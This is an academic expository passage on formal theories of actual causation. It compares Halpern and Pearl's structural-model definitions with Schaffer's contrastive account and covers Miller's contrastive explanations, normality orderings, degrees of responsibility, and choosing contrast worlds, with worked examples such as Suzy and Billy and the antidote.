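Halpern uses an intervention where Schaffer uses the boxed arrow, which he took from Lewis. In *Causes and Explanations*, which contains the 2005 definition, Halpern and Pearl note that an intervention can naturally be read as Lewis's kind of counterfactual, because replacing one equation and leaving the others alone gives the "closest world" in which the variable has its new value. If the speaker has a set of alternatives in mind, such as all the honest ways to get a bicycle, the condition should hold for every one of them.

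Schaffer's four verdicts on the train follow directly, because $[S \leftarrow 0](A = 0)$ and $[S \leftarrow 2](A = 2)$ are true in the model, while $[S \leftarrow 2](A = 0)$ and $[S \leftarrow 0](A = 2)$ are false.

Since $\psi$ rules out $\varphi$, Schaffer's formula implies $[\vec{X} \leftarrow \vec{x}']\,\neg\varphi$, which is AC2 with nothing frozen. So if a claim about a single variable is true on Schaffer's rough condition, the same variable's value is a cause on Halpern's definition. (If the cause combines several variables, it may break AC3. "Dropping the match and sneezing, rather than doing neither, caused the fire" can be true for Schaffer, but for Halpern the sneeze has to go.)

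The converse is false, and Suzy is the counterexample. But there is a way to translate in that direction as well. Whenever $\vec{X} = \vec{x}$ is a cause of $\varphi$ for Halpern, some set of frozen variables and some alternative $\vec{x}'$ make this true:

$$(M_{\vec{W} \leftarrow \vec{w}}, \vec{u}) \models [\vec{X} \leftarrow \vec{x}']\,\neg\varphi,$$

where $M_{\vec{W} \leftarrow \vec{w}}$ is the same model with the frozen variables held at their actual values. In other words, a cause on Halpern's definition is something that passes Schaffer's test in a version of the model with certain facts held fixed. In the model where Billy's rock can't hit the bottle, Suzy's throwing rather than keeping still causes it to shatter rather than stay intact.

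| | Schaffer | Halpern |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative to the cause | the speaker or the conversation picks it | any other value in the model will do |
| Alternative to the effect | the speaker or the conversation picks it | the effect's not happening |
| Other events | whatever would follow from the change | may stay frozen at their actual values |
| Superfluous detail in the cause | allowed | excluded |
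| Without the contrasts, the claim is | incomplete | true or false, given a model and a context |

The "any other value" entry makes Halpern's definition look like Montminy and Russo's invariantist proposal, on which c causes e if some relevant alternative to c would have made a significant difference. On their account, norms and expectations limit which alternatives are relevant. In Halpern's basic definition, only the range of each variable limits the alternatives, although he and Hitchcock later add a limit based on how normal the alternatives are.

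None of the chapter or section headings in Halpern's *Actual Causality* mentions contrast, though the modeling chapter has a short section on the range of variables, which comes nearest. Hitchcock, however, writes in *Trumping and contrastive causation* (2011) that he and Schaffer have both argued that causation has a contrastive structure. Structural models can represent this contrast. *Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models* (2023) puts "rather than" into them by choosing one actual assignment of values to all the variables and one contrasting assignment. The cause is the difference between the two assignments in the variables whose values are set outside the model, and the effect is the difference in the rest. Throwing a rock rather than a pebble causes the window to shatter rather than crack, while throwing a rock rather than nothing causes it to shatter rather than stay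 intact. The paper presents this as slightly simpler than Schaffer's account or Halpern and Hitchcock's, because it needs only one contrast world. But with only one, a claim about stealing a bicycle "rather than getting it honestly" would have to become several claims, one each for buying, borrowing and renting.

### Adding an explicit contrast

Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, added contrasts to Halpern's framework for a practical purpose. He wanted computer programs to be able to explain their outputs, and people who ask for an explanation usually expected some other output. He distinguishes two kinds of question:

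- *Why P rather than Q?* Here P happened, Q did not, and the two are incompatible. Miller calls Q the foil.
- *Why P but Q?* Here both happened, in two different situations. Following Petri Ylikoski, he calls Q the surrogate, because it stands in for something that might have happened in the first situation.

Gijsbers drew nearly the same distinction between Lipton's example of an evening at the theatre and the comparison of Smith, who got paresis, with Jones, who did not.

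The answer to a question with a foil is a pair, $\langle \vec{X} = \vec{x},\ \vec{X} = \vec{y} \rangle$, which gives the actual values of some variables and the values they would need for Q. The pair has to meet five conditions. First, the actual values are part of an actual cause of P. Second, Q is false. Third, under some intervention on the model, the values needed for Q are part of an actual cause of Q. Fourth, no variable has the same value in both halves of the pair, which is Miller's version of Lipton's difference condition. Fifth, no other variable can be added to the pair without breaking one of the other conditions.

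Miller's example is a program that identifies arthropods in pictures from five features. The program labels an animal "unknown" if the features don't match those of any animal on its list.

| | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

Suppose that the program labels a picture "bee". It would not have done so if any one of the five features had been different, so all five are actual causes of the label. The answer to "Why a bee?" could therefore list all five. If the user asks "Why a bee rather than a fly?", the legs, the number of eyes and the compound eyes drop out, because a fly shares them. The answer is that the animal has a stinger rather than none, and four wings rather than two.

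Schaffer would not accept both of these pairs as causal claims as they stand. If the animal had had two wings but kept its stinger, the program would have labeled it "unknown", not "fly". So its having four wings rather than two did not cause the program to label it "bee" rather than "fly". Only changing both features would change the label to "fly", and Miller proves a theorem to this effect about the contrastive causes taken together. Taken individually, his pairs are differences between two causal histories, which is much closer to what Lipton had in mind.

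If the user instead has two pictures and asks why one was classified as a bee and the other as a fly, the answer is the same, but it is easier to find because both situations are actual and the user doesn't have to construct a hypothetical fly. The two situations can also involve different models. For example, someone may ask why a program gives a new result for an old picture after an update, and the answer may cite a changed equation. It also makes sense to ask why the result stayed the same despite the update.

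Miller also considers the assumption, which a "rather than" question takes for granted, that exactly one of P and Q had to happen. Under that assumption, the contrastive causes of P rather than Q, as he defines them, are the ordinary actual causes of P. Gijsbers similarly argued that "rather than *Candide*" allows us to assume that Lipton went to one of the two plays.

### Repairs to Miller's definition

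A cause is not always a good explanation, because the listener may already know about it. Halpern and Pearl therefore defined an explanation relative to the contexts that a person considers possible, and required it to give that person new information. Miller based a contrastive definition on theirs. McAreavey and Liu show that a fault in Halpern and Pearl's definition carries over to Miller's.

Suppose that lightning is enough to start a forest fire, while a dropped match starts one only if there is spilled benzine. Someone knows that lightning struck and that there was benzine if anyone dropped a match, and asks why there was a fire rather than no fire. Miller's definition gives four answers, one of which is that nobody dropped a match, rather than somebody dropping one.

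This comes from the old definition of explanation. Lightning alone doesn't count as an explanation because, in contexts where somebody also dropped a match into the benzine, either source was sufficient for the fire and neither was an actual cause by itself. The definition therefore adds a detail about the match, so "lightning and no match" and "lightning and a match" both count as explanations. The contrastive version keeps only this irrelevant detail.

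McAreavey and Liu offer two replacements. The first uses the definition of explanation that Halpern later adopted, and its only informative answer is that somebody rather than nobody dropped a match. The second uses a definition by Borner, which also allows the benzine as an informative answer, since the match would have done nothing without it. Both still accept the lightning, which the questioner already knew about, as an uninformative answer.

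They also show that Miller's definition and both replacements can be constructed by the same method. Their proofs assume that the fact and the foil are incompatible, which Miller's proof left implicit. The method starts from any definition of a plain, non-contrastive explanation. It takes part of an explanation of what happened and part of an explanation of the foil in some hypothetical setting, and keeps the variables whose values differ. It follows that a contrastive explanation of this kind is only as good as the plain explanation it is built from. Schaffer instead treats the contrastive relation as basic, and for him a plain causal claim is true only because the conversation supplies its contrasts.

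### Who chooses the variables?

On Halpern's definition, one event causes another only in a model, and whether it does can differ between two models of the same situation. This looks like a serious objection, because whether faulty wiring caused a house fire shouldn't depend on how somebody writes down some equations.

Halpern and Pearl call this "a feature of our model, not a bug". They think it rightly moves the dispute to which model better represents the parts of the world that people want to reason about, which they say people already argue about informally and in court. In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) separate choosing a model's variables, which is partly subjective, from writing its equations. Once someone has chosen the variables, the equations are objective, because they describe what would happen under interventions and anyone can in principle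 check them. In Halpern and Hitchcock's example of a bad traffic accident, a traffic engineer blames the design of the road, an educator blames poor driving lessons, a sociologist blames the pub near the highway, and a psychologist blames the driver's recent breakup. Each answer is reasonable, and some choice of variables produces each one, without any disagreement about the facts.

They don't conclude that any model is as good as any other. A lawyer who argues that faulty brakes caused an accident has to be able to justify the model, and the other side has to know what counts as a fair objection to it. Some sets of variables don't have well-defined equations. In *Actual Causation*, McDonald argues that any analysis based on causal models also needs a theory of which models are apt, and starts from the requirement that an accurate model imply only true claims about the situation.

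In the two-source fire, the choice of model changes what counts as a cause. In the simple model, only the lightning and the match together are a cause. A second model adds variables for whether the fire was started by lightning alone, by the match alone, or by both. Neither source acted alone, so we can freeze the first two variables at 0, and then taking away the lightning removes the fire. The same goes for the match, so each is a cause by itself. A third model keeps only "match alone" of these three variables, and the fire starts if there is lightning or if the match acts alone. In that model, the lightning is a cause and the match is not even part of one.

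Halpern defends all three verdicts. He argues that including the mechanism of the fire in a model suggests that the modeler cares about it, and that the last model is for someone who cares only about whether lightning was responsible. This is a fair defense of the first two models. The last is harder to accept, because a lawyer could use it in the arsonist's defense. The prosecutor could reply that the model represents whether the match acted alone but not whether the lightning did, and that nothing about the fire justifies the difference. Halpern and Pearl want people to argue about models in this way, but the definition can't help to settle the argument.

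Ned Hall's railway engineer, who flips a switch between two tracks that later rejoin, raises a different difficulty, since nobody in that case seems to disagree about what matters. If one variable records which track the train takes, flipping the switch is not a cause of the arrival. Hall uses two variables instead, $LT$ for the train's going on the left track and $RT$ for its going on the right. With $F = 1$ for the flip and $A = 1$ for the arrival,

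$$RT = F, \qquad LT = 1 - F, \qquad A = \max(LT, RT).$$

The train did not go on the left track. If we hold that fact fixed and undo the flip, the train is on neither track and never arrives. So the flip counts as a cause of the arrival, though hardly anyone believes it is one.

We can't solve this by forbidding that kind of freezing, because Suzy's throw counts as a cause only if we freeze the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit, just as the flip counts as one only if we freeze the fact that the train didn't go left. Halpern instead excludes the flip by considering how normal the alternatives are. He sets aside the world in which the switch points left and the train still doesn't go left, because it is less normal than what actually happened. But a world in which Billy throws accurately at an intact bottle and doesn't hit it seems abnormal in the same way, so anyone who excludes the first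 world needs a reason to keep the second.

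## Normality: which alternatives count, and how much

Halpern's answer to Hall, that some alternatives are too abnormal to count, is part of a general theory he developed with Christopher Hitchcock. They rank possible situations by how normal they are, and the ranking limits which alternatives to a cause we may consider. The ranking also makes some things better causes of an event than others.

### Same equations, different judgements

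Halpern and Hitchcock motivate the theory with pairs of stories with the same structure. In one story, an assassin plans to poison someone's coffee but has a change of heart and doesn't. A bodyguard adds an antidote that would have neutralized any poison, and the person drinks the coffee and survives. Most people deny that the antidote caused the survival, since there was no poison to neutralize.

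Let $N$ be 1 if the assassin puts no poison in the coffee, $B$ be 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote, and $V$ be 1 if the victim survives. Here is the model, beside the one for the forest fire that lightning or a dropped match would have started:

$$V = \max(N, B), \qquad FF = \max(L, MD).$$

All six variables are in fact 1, and the two sets of equations differ only in their letters, so a definition that uses only the equations has to treat the antidote as it treats the match. Halpern and Hitchcock use the 2005 definition, on which the match by itself is a cause of the fire. The antidote is then a cause of the survival, because the victim's life depends on it if we suppose that the assassin did use the poison. The modified definition of 2015 has the same problem. It makes the lightning and the match a cause only in combination, and it does the same with the missing poison and the antidote,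 so the antidote is still "part of a cause".

Halpern and Hitchcock call this the problem of isomorphism, after the mathematical word for sameness of structure. Their other pair involves preemption. In the version of the rock story where Billy throws only if Suzy doesn't, nearly everyone says that Suzy broke the window. Now suppose that two bodyguards want to look as though they have foiled a poisoning. The first puts an antidote in the drink, and the second adds poison only once the antidote is in. Let $A$ be 1 if the first bodyguard adds the antidote and $Q$ be 1 if the second leaves the poison out. Then

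$$Q = 1 - A, \qquad V = \max(A, Q),$$

which are the equations for Suzy and Billy. Yet most people, though not all, deny that the antidote saved the victim, because without it there would have been no poison.

Halpern and Pearl suggested in 2005 that some alternatives are too far-fetched to consider. Halpern argued in 2008 that this can't solve the problem unless we judge how far-fetched an alternative is by comparing it with what actually happened.

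### Ranking the alternatives

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller observed that when people imagine an event not happening, they tend to change something unusual in what led to it and leave the routine parts alone. Halpern illustrates this with someone who always leaves work at 5:30 and gets home at 6:00. One day the traffic is terrible and they get home at 6:10. Leaving at 5:20 might have got them home on time, and ordinary traffic would have too, but people blame the traffic. Ordinary traffic would have made the day more normal, whereas leaving early would have made it less normal.

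To represent this, Halpern and Hitchcock add an ordering to the model. An extended causal model is a pair $(M, \succeq)$, where $M$ is a structural model and $\succeq$ ranks worlds by normality. A world here assigns a value to every variable except those whose values are set outside the model, and it need not obey the equations. For example, one world in the fire model has a dropped match, no lightning and no fire. "$s \succeq s'$" means that $s$ is at least as normal as $s'$, and "$s \succ s'$" that it is strictly more normal. Every world is at least as normal as itself, and if $s \succeq s'$ and $s' \succeq s''$, then $s \succeq s''$. The ordering is partial, so some pairs of worlds can't be compared. In a tie, by contrast, each world is at least as normal as the other.

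The second condition of the definition, AC2, requires some set of changes that removes the effect. Halpern and Hitchcock add a clause about the world that would result from those changes, which we can call the witness world:

$$s_{\text{witness}} \succeq s_{\text{actual}}.$$

That is, the witness world must be at least as normal as what actually happened. The rest of the definition stays the same.

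Halpern and Hitchcock use a rule of thumb to order worlds by normality, though they don't offer a full theory of where the ordering comes from. If some variables have more typical values in one world than in another, and none have less typical values, the first world is more normal. If each world is more typical in some respect, the two are incomparable, unless there is a special reason to rank them.

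This distinguishes the fire case from the antidote case. Lightning strikes and arson are both unusual, so the witness world for the match, which has neither, is more normal than the actual world. Poisoned coffee and antidotes are also both unusual, but the actual world has only the antidote and the witness world has only the poison. Each world is more typical in one respect, so the two are incomparable. The witness world therefore fails the new clause, and the antidote is not a cause.

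*Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic* (2015) first paraphrases the clause as excluding worlds that are less normal than the actual one, but its formal definition has the stricter condition. The difference matters because the poisoned world is incomparable with the actual one, not less normal, so it would survive the paraphrased test and the antidote would again be a cause.

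Halpern's 2008 version used the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's ranking function, which gives each world a number for how surprising it would be. Any two worlds can therefore be compared. To stop the antidote from being a cause, Halpern had to say that a world with the antidote but no poison is more normal than a world with poison but no antidote. Halpern and Hitchcock don't find that ordering so natural, and they prefer to leave the two worlds unranked.

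### Typical equations, and Suzy again

In the example of the two scheming bodyguards, ranking the values of the variables one by one can wrongly make the antidote a cause of the survival. The witness world has poison and no antidote, while the actual world has both, so the witness world is more normal if poison and antidotes are each atypical. Halpern and Hitchcock therefore also rank the ways in which the poison can depend on the antidote. It is most typical for the second bodyguard never to add poison, less typical for him to add it only when the antidote is there, and least typical for him to add it regardless. The witness world requires the least typical of these patterns, because he adds poison with no antidote there, while the actual world requires only the second. The witness world is then more normal in its lack of an antidote but less normal in how the second bodyguard behaves, so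 the two worlds are incomparable and the antidote is not a cause.

They add that it is normally typical for variables to obey their equations. This excludes the flip of Hall's switch as a cause, as long as it is no more typical for the switch to point left than right. The only witness world for the flip has the switch pointing left and the train on neither track, which breaks the equation for the left track and makes that world less normal than the actual one.

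Suzy's throw is a harder case when Billy also throws, a moment later. The 2005 definition lets us suppose that Billy didn't throw, so there is a normal witness world in which nobody throws and the bottle stays on its shelf. On the modified definition, the only witness world is the odd one in which Billy throws accurately but his rock fails to hit the intact bottle. That breaks an equation just as the missing train does, so if we exclude the flip as a cause for that reason, we also exclude Suzy's throw. Normality therefore solves Hall's case without creating a new problem only if we combine it with the 2005 definition.

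Halpern's book *Actual Causality* gives an alternative version that avoids this difficulty by ranking contexts, the values that come from outside the model, instead of worlds. What matters is how normal the contexts are in which the altered facts would hold without any intervention. In the bottle example, the altered facts are that Suzy doesn't throw, Billy's rock doesn't hit, and the bottle stays intact. All three hold in the ordinary context where neither child throws. By contrast, no context puts Hall's train on neither track.

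### What "normal" means

Halpern and Hitchcock deliberately use one ordering to represent several senses of "normal". The word can mean frequent, in line with a rule (a moral rule, a law or a company's policy), or working properly, as when a heart beats as it should. They think people often use one sense as a stand-in for another, sometimes badly, as when schools forced left-handed children to write with their right hands because most people are right-handed.

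They acknowledge that if norms help determine what caused what, causation seems to become subjective, context-dependent and vague. They reply that the equations are still objective. Actual causation is a more specialized notion that people use after the event, largely to assign responsibility, and they think philosophers are wrong to look for the same objectivity there. On their account, the ordering does not change what would have happened if someone had acted differently, only which of these facts make something a cause.

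In *Structural Equations and Beyond*, Huber (2013) rejects this division. He derives both the causal laws and the facts about normality from a single ordering that governs counterfactuals, and he concludes that actual causation is a hybrid and the wrong concept to focus on.

Another worry is whether anyone could hold such an ordering in their head. Halpern and Hitchcock (2012), in *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models*, imagine a doctor who thinks about a headache using only five yes-or-no variables, such as stress and aspirin. These variables give 32 worlds, which have about $2.6 \times 10^{35}$ strict orderings, and storing the equations and the ordering separately would take nearly 200 bits. Halpern and Hitchcock instead derive most of the ordering from the equations, since a world in which head trauma leads to a headache is, other things being equal, more normal than one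 in which it doesn't. The doctor then has to remember only the exceptions.

An anonymous referee gave Halpern and Hitchcock a case that needs an exception. After abnormally heavy rain, a dam holds and a town escapes a flood. Dams typically hold, so a world where this one breaks is less normal than the actual world, and the dam's holding doesn't count as a cause of the town's escape. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest that what is typical for the dam could depend on the rain, because it would not be atypical for a dam to break in such a storm. This works, but it shows how much the theory's success depends on choosing the normality ordering with the right answer already in mind.

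### The train switch under two orderings

In the model of Schaffer's switch, the setting $S$ fixes the outcome $A$, and there are three worlds that obey the equations: a derailment ($S = A = 0$), a slow arrival ($S = A = 1$), which is what happened, and a fast arrival ($S = A = 2$). Suppose first that the express is the usual service and nobody ever sends a train down the broken track. Then

$$\text{fast arrival} \succ \text{slow arrival} \succ \text{derailment}.$$

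Now suppose that the switch has been stuck at broken all week, trains have been derailing there every day, and no express has run for years. In the statistical sense of "normal", the ordering is reversed:

$$\text{derailment} \succ \text{slow arrival} \succ \text{fast arrival}.$$

| Did setting the switch to local cause this? | Express usual | Derailment usual |
|---|---|---|
| The passengers arrive | no | yes |
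| The passengers arrive slowly | yes (witness: the express) | yes (witness: the derailment) |

The passengers fail to arrive only in the derailment world, which satisfies the new clause only under the second ordering. So someone who expected the express is right under the first ordering, and someone who expected a derailment is right under the second. Schaffer's account explains this by their different contrasts. The ordering gives much the same result without anyone naming a contrast.

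But a normality ordering is less precise than a contrast. Under the second ordering, we can no longer use the express as a witness, although it remains true that the local setting rather than the express made the passengers arrive slowly rather than fast. The sense of "normal" also matters. A derailment that happens every day is still a failure of the railway, so someone who ranks worlds by how the railway ought to work will keep the first ordering. And if people decline to rank the three worlds at all, neither alternative satisfies the clause, so the local setting is not a cause even of the slow arrival. That is hard to believe, because not knowing what is normal on a railway shouldn't mean that its switches cause nothing.

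### Better and worse causes

The normality ordering can also be used to compare causes. A witness world for a cause is a best witness if no other witness world for that cause is strictly more normal. One cause of an event is better than another if its best witness is more normal than the other's. Halpern and Hitchcock expect people to be more willing to call something a cause the better a cause it is, and they think that when people speak of "the" cause they mean the best one.

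Their legal example comes from a 1910 case. Anne negligently spills gasoline, Bob throws a cigarette into it, and there is a fire. The law treats Anne's negligence as a cause of the fire if Bob was merely careless, but not if he acted maliciously. In both versions, the fire depends on both their actions.

Halpern and Hitchcock rank the two people's faults with the law's scale of guilt, on which intending harm is worse than negligence. They treat Bob's carelessness, which consists in not noticing the gasoline, as the mildest of the three faults. To find out whether Anne's negligence is a cause, we remove it and leave Bob as he was, and vice versa. So the witness world for each person still contains the other's fault:

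| | Fault left in Anne's witness world | Fault left in Bob's witness world | Better cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob is careless | Bob's carelessness | Anne's negligence | Anne |
| Bob is malicious | Bob's malice | Anne's negligence | Bob |

Anne did the same thing in both cases, but she is a worse cause when Bob is malicious, because the world without her negligence still contains a man trying to start a fire. The theory therefore explains why Bob's motive matters to a judgement about Anne. But it doesn't quite match the legal rule. Both of Anne's witness worlds are more normal than what happened, so she is still a cause of the fire when Bob is malicious, whereas under the legal rule she is not a cause at all.

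Grading causes can also explain why they seem weaker the further they are from their effects. In *Regina v. Faulkner*, an Irish case of 1877, a lit match aboard a ship set fire to a cask of rum. As Halpern and Hitchcock tell the story, the ship burned, the insurer Lloyd's lost a great deal of money, and a ruined insurance executive killed himself. His widow sued, and the court held that lighting the match was not a cause of his death. For the death to depend on the match, there had to be rum nearby, more flammable material near the rum, an insurance policy with Lloyd's and an unstable executive. Its dependence on Lloyd's loss required only the last of these. If all of these circumstances are atypical, the loss has a more normal witness than the match, and so is a better cause. The grade depends on how many unusual circumstances a cause needs, rather than on how many links separate it from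 the effect.

That argument uses the 2005 definition, which lets us assume there is no rum or policy when we test the loss. The modified definition keeps them, so the witness world for the loss is one where the match lights the rum, the insured ship burns and Lloyd's somehow loses nothing. In the witness world for the match, nobody lights it and everything else follows as usual. That world is more normal, so the match becomes a better cause of the suicide than the loss. Halpern and Hitchcock say that their recipe would treat the various cases similarly under other definitions, except probably the legal example. But under the modified definition, the recipe still handles the legal example and no longer makes causes fade.

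### Counting changes instead of ranking them

Hana Chockler and Halpern had proposed another way to grade causes in 2004, which they called the degree of responsibility. It ignores normality and counts changes. Let $k$ be the smallest number of other variables whose values we have to change before the effect depends on the cause. The cause's degree of responsibility is then

$$\frac{1}{k + 1}.$$

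Something that isn't a cause has degree 0. If the effect already depends on the cause, $k$ is 0 and the degree is 1.

Take a vote between two candidates with 19 voters. If the result is 10 to 9, each of the winner's supporters has degree 1, since any of them could have changed the result alone. If it is 17 to 2, seven of the winner's other supporters have to change sides before one more vote matters, so each supporter has degree $1/8$. At 19 to 0 the figure is $1/10$. (The modified definition gives a similar result, since it takes eight of the 17 supporters together to make a cause.)

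The measure reflects the idea that a vote matters less in a landslide, but it doesn't depend on who the voters are. Halpern's *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) discusses an example from Jonathan Livengood. Jack and Jill live in an overwhelmingly Republican district, and neither votes. Jill would normally have voted Democrat but is disgusted with the process. Jack would normally have voted Republican but sees that his vote isn't needed. Suppose the Republican wins 17 to 2. If seven Republican voters had voted Democrat, the result would have been 10 to 9, and a Democratic vote from Jack would then have made it a tie. The same is true of Jill, so each has a degree of responsibility of $1/8$ for the Republican victory. Yet it seems much more natural to blame the result on Jill's not voting.

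Normality makes Jill's abstention a better cause than Jack's, because a world in which Jill votes Democrat is much more normal than an otherwise identical one in which Jack does. Halpern also concludes that if we use normality to decide what counts as a cause, Jill's abstention counts and Jack's doesn't. This is less clear, because seven Republicans vote Democrat in both witness worlds, and if that is atypical of them, even Jill's witness world is incomparable with the actual one. The comparison between Jack and Jill doesn't have this problem, since the same seven defect in both worlds. Halpern allows causes to be graded this way without requiring the witness to be as normal as the actual world, and that seems the better use of the normality ordering here.

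### Cause without default

In *Cause without Default*, Thomas Blanchard and Schaffer (2017) argue against adding to causal models any distinction between default states, which are normal or expected, and deviant ones, which depart from them. They attribute the isomorphism problem to faulty models, arguing that two stories that differ in their causes can have the same equations only if the modeler has left something important out of at least one of the models. They treat the effect of norms on what people say as a matter of psychology. Norms influence which alternatives people think of, and this affects their judgements about causes without affecting the causes.

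The antidote is a good test of the diagnosis, because Halpern and Hitchcock themselves mention, in a footnote, a missing variable that solves the problem. Let $R$ be 1 if the antidote neutralizes some poison. Then

$$R = \min(1 - N, B), \qquad V = \max(N, R).$$

There was no poison, so $R = 0$. These equations have the same form as those for Suzy and Billy both throwing rocks, with the assassin's restraint in place of Suzy's throw and the antidote in place of Billy's. The antidote is a backup that never came into play, so it isn't a cause, or part of one, under any of the definitions, and no normality ordering is needed to rule it out.

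Halpern and Hitchcock call the model with $R$ arguably preferable to their own solution, and there is a good reason to agree. Halpern asks whether we would feel differently about the antidote in a world where poisoning was common or accepted. The theory of normality implies that we should. If coffee usually contains poison and antidotes are still rare, the world with poison and no antidote is more normal than the actual one, so the antidote counts as a cause of the survival. But the antidote still had nothing to neutralize, so it seems no more of a cause where poisoning is common than where it is rare. The model with $R$ gets this right.

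Brad Weslake's lamp example makes the same point without norms. Three switches each have the positions −1, 0 and 1, and the lamp is on when at least two switches agree. The first switch is actually at 1 and the other two are at −1. The first switch seems irrelevant, but on the 2005 definition its position is a cause of the lamp being on, because if we suppose that the second switch is at 1, the lamp is on with the first at 1 and off with the first at 0. Normality can't help, since no position is more normal than any other. Adding a variable for each position that records whether at least two switches are there does help.

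Halpern then describes a lamp that is on when at least one of the three positions is empty. With three switches and three positions, this condition is equivalent to the earlier one, so the equation for the lamp is the same. The natural extra variables now record which positions are empty. When the model includes them, the first switch is a cause, because it could have filled the empty position, 0. Halpern finds this reasonable for such a lamp. So whether the first switch is a cause depends on the mechanism, not only on the equations for the original variables, much as Blanchard and Schaffer would expect.

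It is difficult to say which extra variables a model ought to have. The antidote model with $R$ has the same equations as the earlier model of the forest fire in which a variable records whether the match acted alone. On that model, the lightning caused the fire and the match was not even part of a cause. We therefore need a reason to add $R$ to the antidote case but not its counterpart to the fire. The reason is presumably that the match really did set light to the wood, and leaving that out misrepresents the fire, whereas the antidote did not act on any poison. This difference concerns the mechanism, not norms, so it supports Blanchard and Schaffer. But the argument covers only these two cases, and a general theory needs a rule. McDonald's paper on apt models opens with Blanchard and Schaffer's remark that one can ask whether a representation "is faithful to reality", then collects the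 principles that everyone accepts and examines others that people have proposed.

Halpern gave several reasons for keeping normality. It helps with voters like Jack and Jill, it allows causes to come in degrees, and people seem to consult it. Blanchard and Schaffer can accept most of this. If norms affect which alternatives people think of, they will also affect which causes people consider best, even if causation itself has nothing to do with norms. The rule about Anne and Bob is harder to dismiss as a quirk of psychology, because courts apply it deliberately. Still, a court has to decide who should pay, so it could be ranking people's responsibility for the fire and calling that causation.

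Both sides think that there is an objective causal structure and that norms influence what people pick out as causes. Halpern and Hitchcock treat this selection as part of the concept of actual causation, because they think people use the concept to find the best place to intervene. Lewis and the other philosophers who speak of "invidious" discrimination among causes treat it as separate from the concept. Experiments on norms, such as those by Joshua Knobe and his colleagues, can show that the selection happens, but not whether it is part of the concept.

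### Could a model always do without it?

Another of Halpern's reasons is technical. He proved that adding suitable variables to the model always removes the need for one of the changes he and Pearl made to their definition in 2005. He has no such theorem for normality, and suspects that normality may handle some cases that adding variables cannot.

Halpern also found that, without normality, a *conservative extension* of a model can change what counts as a cause. Such an extension adds variables without changing what would follow from any intervention on the old ones. Suppose $C = 1$ and $E = 1$ are unconnected facts, and we add a variable $X$, which is normally 1, and let $E$ become 0 if $C$ and $X$ are both 0. This extension is conservative because $X$ stays at 1 unless someone intervenes on it. But on the 2005 definition, $C = 1$ is now a cause of $E = 1$, because $E$ depends on $C$ when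 $X$ is set to 0. Halpern then adds a variable that copies $X$ and adjusts the equation for $E$ again, so that $C = 1$ is no longer a cause. He can keep adding variables in this way, so the answer to "Did $C$ cause $E$?" goes back and forth forever as the model becomes more detailed.

Each return to "yes" relies on a variable having an abnormal value. Halpern shows that this can't happen if the ordering treats such departures as abnormal. More exactly, suppose that any world in which a new variable breaks its equation fails to be at least as normal as the actual world. Then a single fact that is not a cause in the original model is not a cause in any conservative extension either. Adding detail can still turn a cause into a non-cause, as the extra variables did for Billy's throw, but not the reverse. (A combination of facts can still change from a non-cause to a cause, and may then stop being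 a cause again, but it can't become one a second time.)

This argument for normality doesn't depend on people's judgements about the assassin or voting examples. Blanchard and Schaffer could reply that a well-built model has no place for a variable like $X$. They would be right if $X$ represented nothing real, but it might stand for something that could happen and almost never does, such as the arrival of another assassin. To exclude it, the modeler would have to judge it too unlikely to matter, which is close to a judgement about what is normal.

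Halpern admits that his condition is strong. If we applied it to the throws as well as to the newly added variables, the witness world in which neither Suzy nor Billy throws would fail it, since both throw in the actual context. He thinks the condition is reasonable for variables that nobody had mentioned, because these typically have the values that everyone expected.

Some later theories keep defaults, despite the argument that good models make them unnecessary, but use them to help determine what a causal process is, and not only which alternatives are normal enough to consider. *Causation, Production, and Dependence* includes the list of default and deviant values in the causal model itself, and aims for a relation of causation that doesn't vary from model to model. Gallow (2023), in *How to trace a causal process*, uses the distinction to decide which chains of consequences are causal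 processes. We may be able to trace a chain from the Cuban missile crisis to the absence of a war between the superpowers, but on this theory that isn't enough to show that the crisis prevented one. The process has to follow rules that depend on which states are defaults and which events depart from them. Andreas and Günther, in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, say that an earlier theory of Gallow's, from 2021, may be the high point so far of the counterfactual approach, although they defend a rival to it.

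## Choosing the contrast: a normal world, a small change or a rule

A normality ordering ranks many possible situations. Tianyi Miao's *Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models* needs only one contrast world and suggests two ways of finding it. We can start from a default world, the normal or expected one, and treat what happened as a departure from it. Or we can start from what happened, change one or a few things and work out what follows, which gives a tweaked world. The procedure has four steps:

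1. Write down the variables and equations, with the actual value of every variable.
2. Choose the contrast world. For a default world, give the variables their normal values. For a tweaked world, change the values of one or a few variables that come from outside the model, then recompute the rest from the equations.
3. List the variables whose values differ between the two worlds.
4. Say that the actual values of the outside variables on the list caused the actual values of the other variables on it.

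If $w_a(u)$ is the value of variable $u$ in the actual world and $w_c(u)$ is its value in the contrast world, the list is

$$\mathcal{C} = \{u : w_a(u) \neq w_c(u)\}.$$

Variables that stay the same go unmentioned. Miao compares this to version-control software, which records only the changes between versions of a file. Under this rule, only variables whose values are set outside the model can be causes. To say that a bullet, and not only the assassin, caused a death, we have to reduce the model to the bullet and the death.

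### Two assassins and a coin

Two assassins shoot a victim at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have been fatal. Let $A_1$ be 1 if the first assassin shoots, $A_2$ be 1 if the second shoots, and $D$ be 1 if the victim dies, with each variable 0 otherwise. Then $D = \max(A_1, A_2)$.

| | $A_1$ | $A_2$ | $D$ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| Default world: nobody shoots | 0 | 0 | 0 | the two shots caused the death |
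| Tweaked world: the first assassin does not shoot | 0 | 1 | 1 | the first shot caused nothing |

All three variables differ between the default world and the actual one, so under the rule both shots are the cause of the death. In the tweaked world the second bullet still kills the victim. Only the first shot differs from the actual world, so the comparison shows no effect of that shot. We could also have reached the default world by a tweak that changes both shots. The verdicts therefore differ because of how much we change, not where we start.

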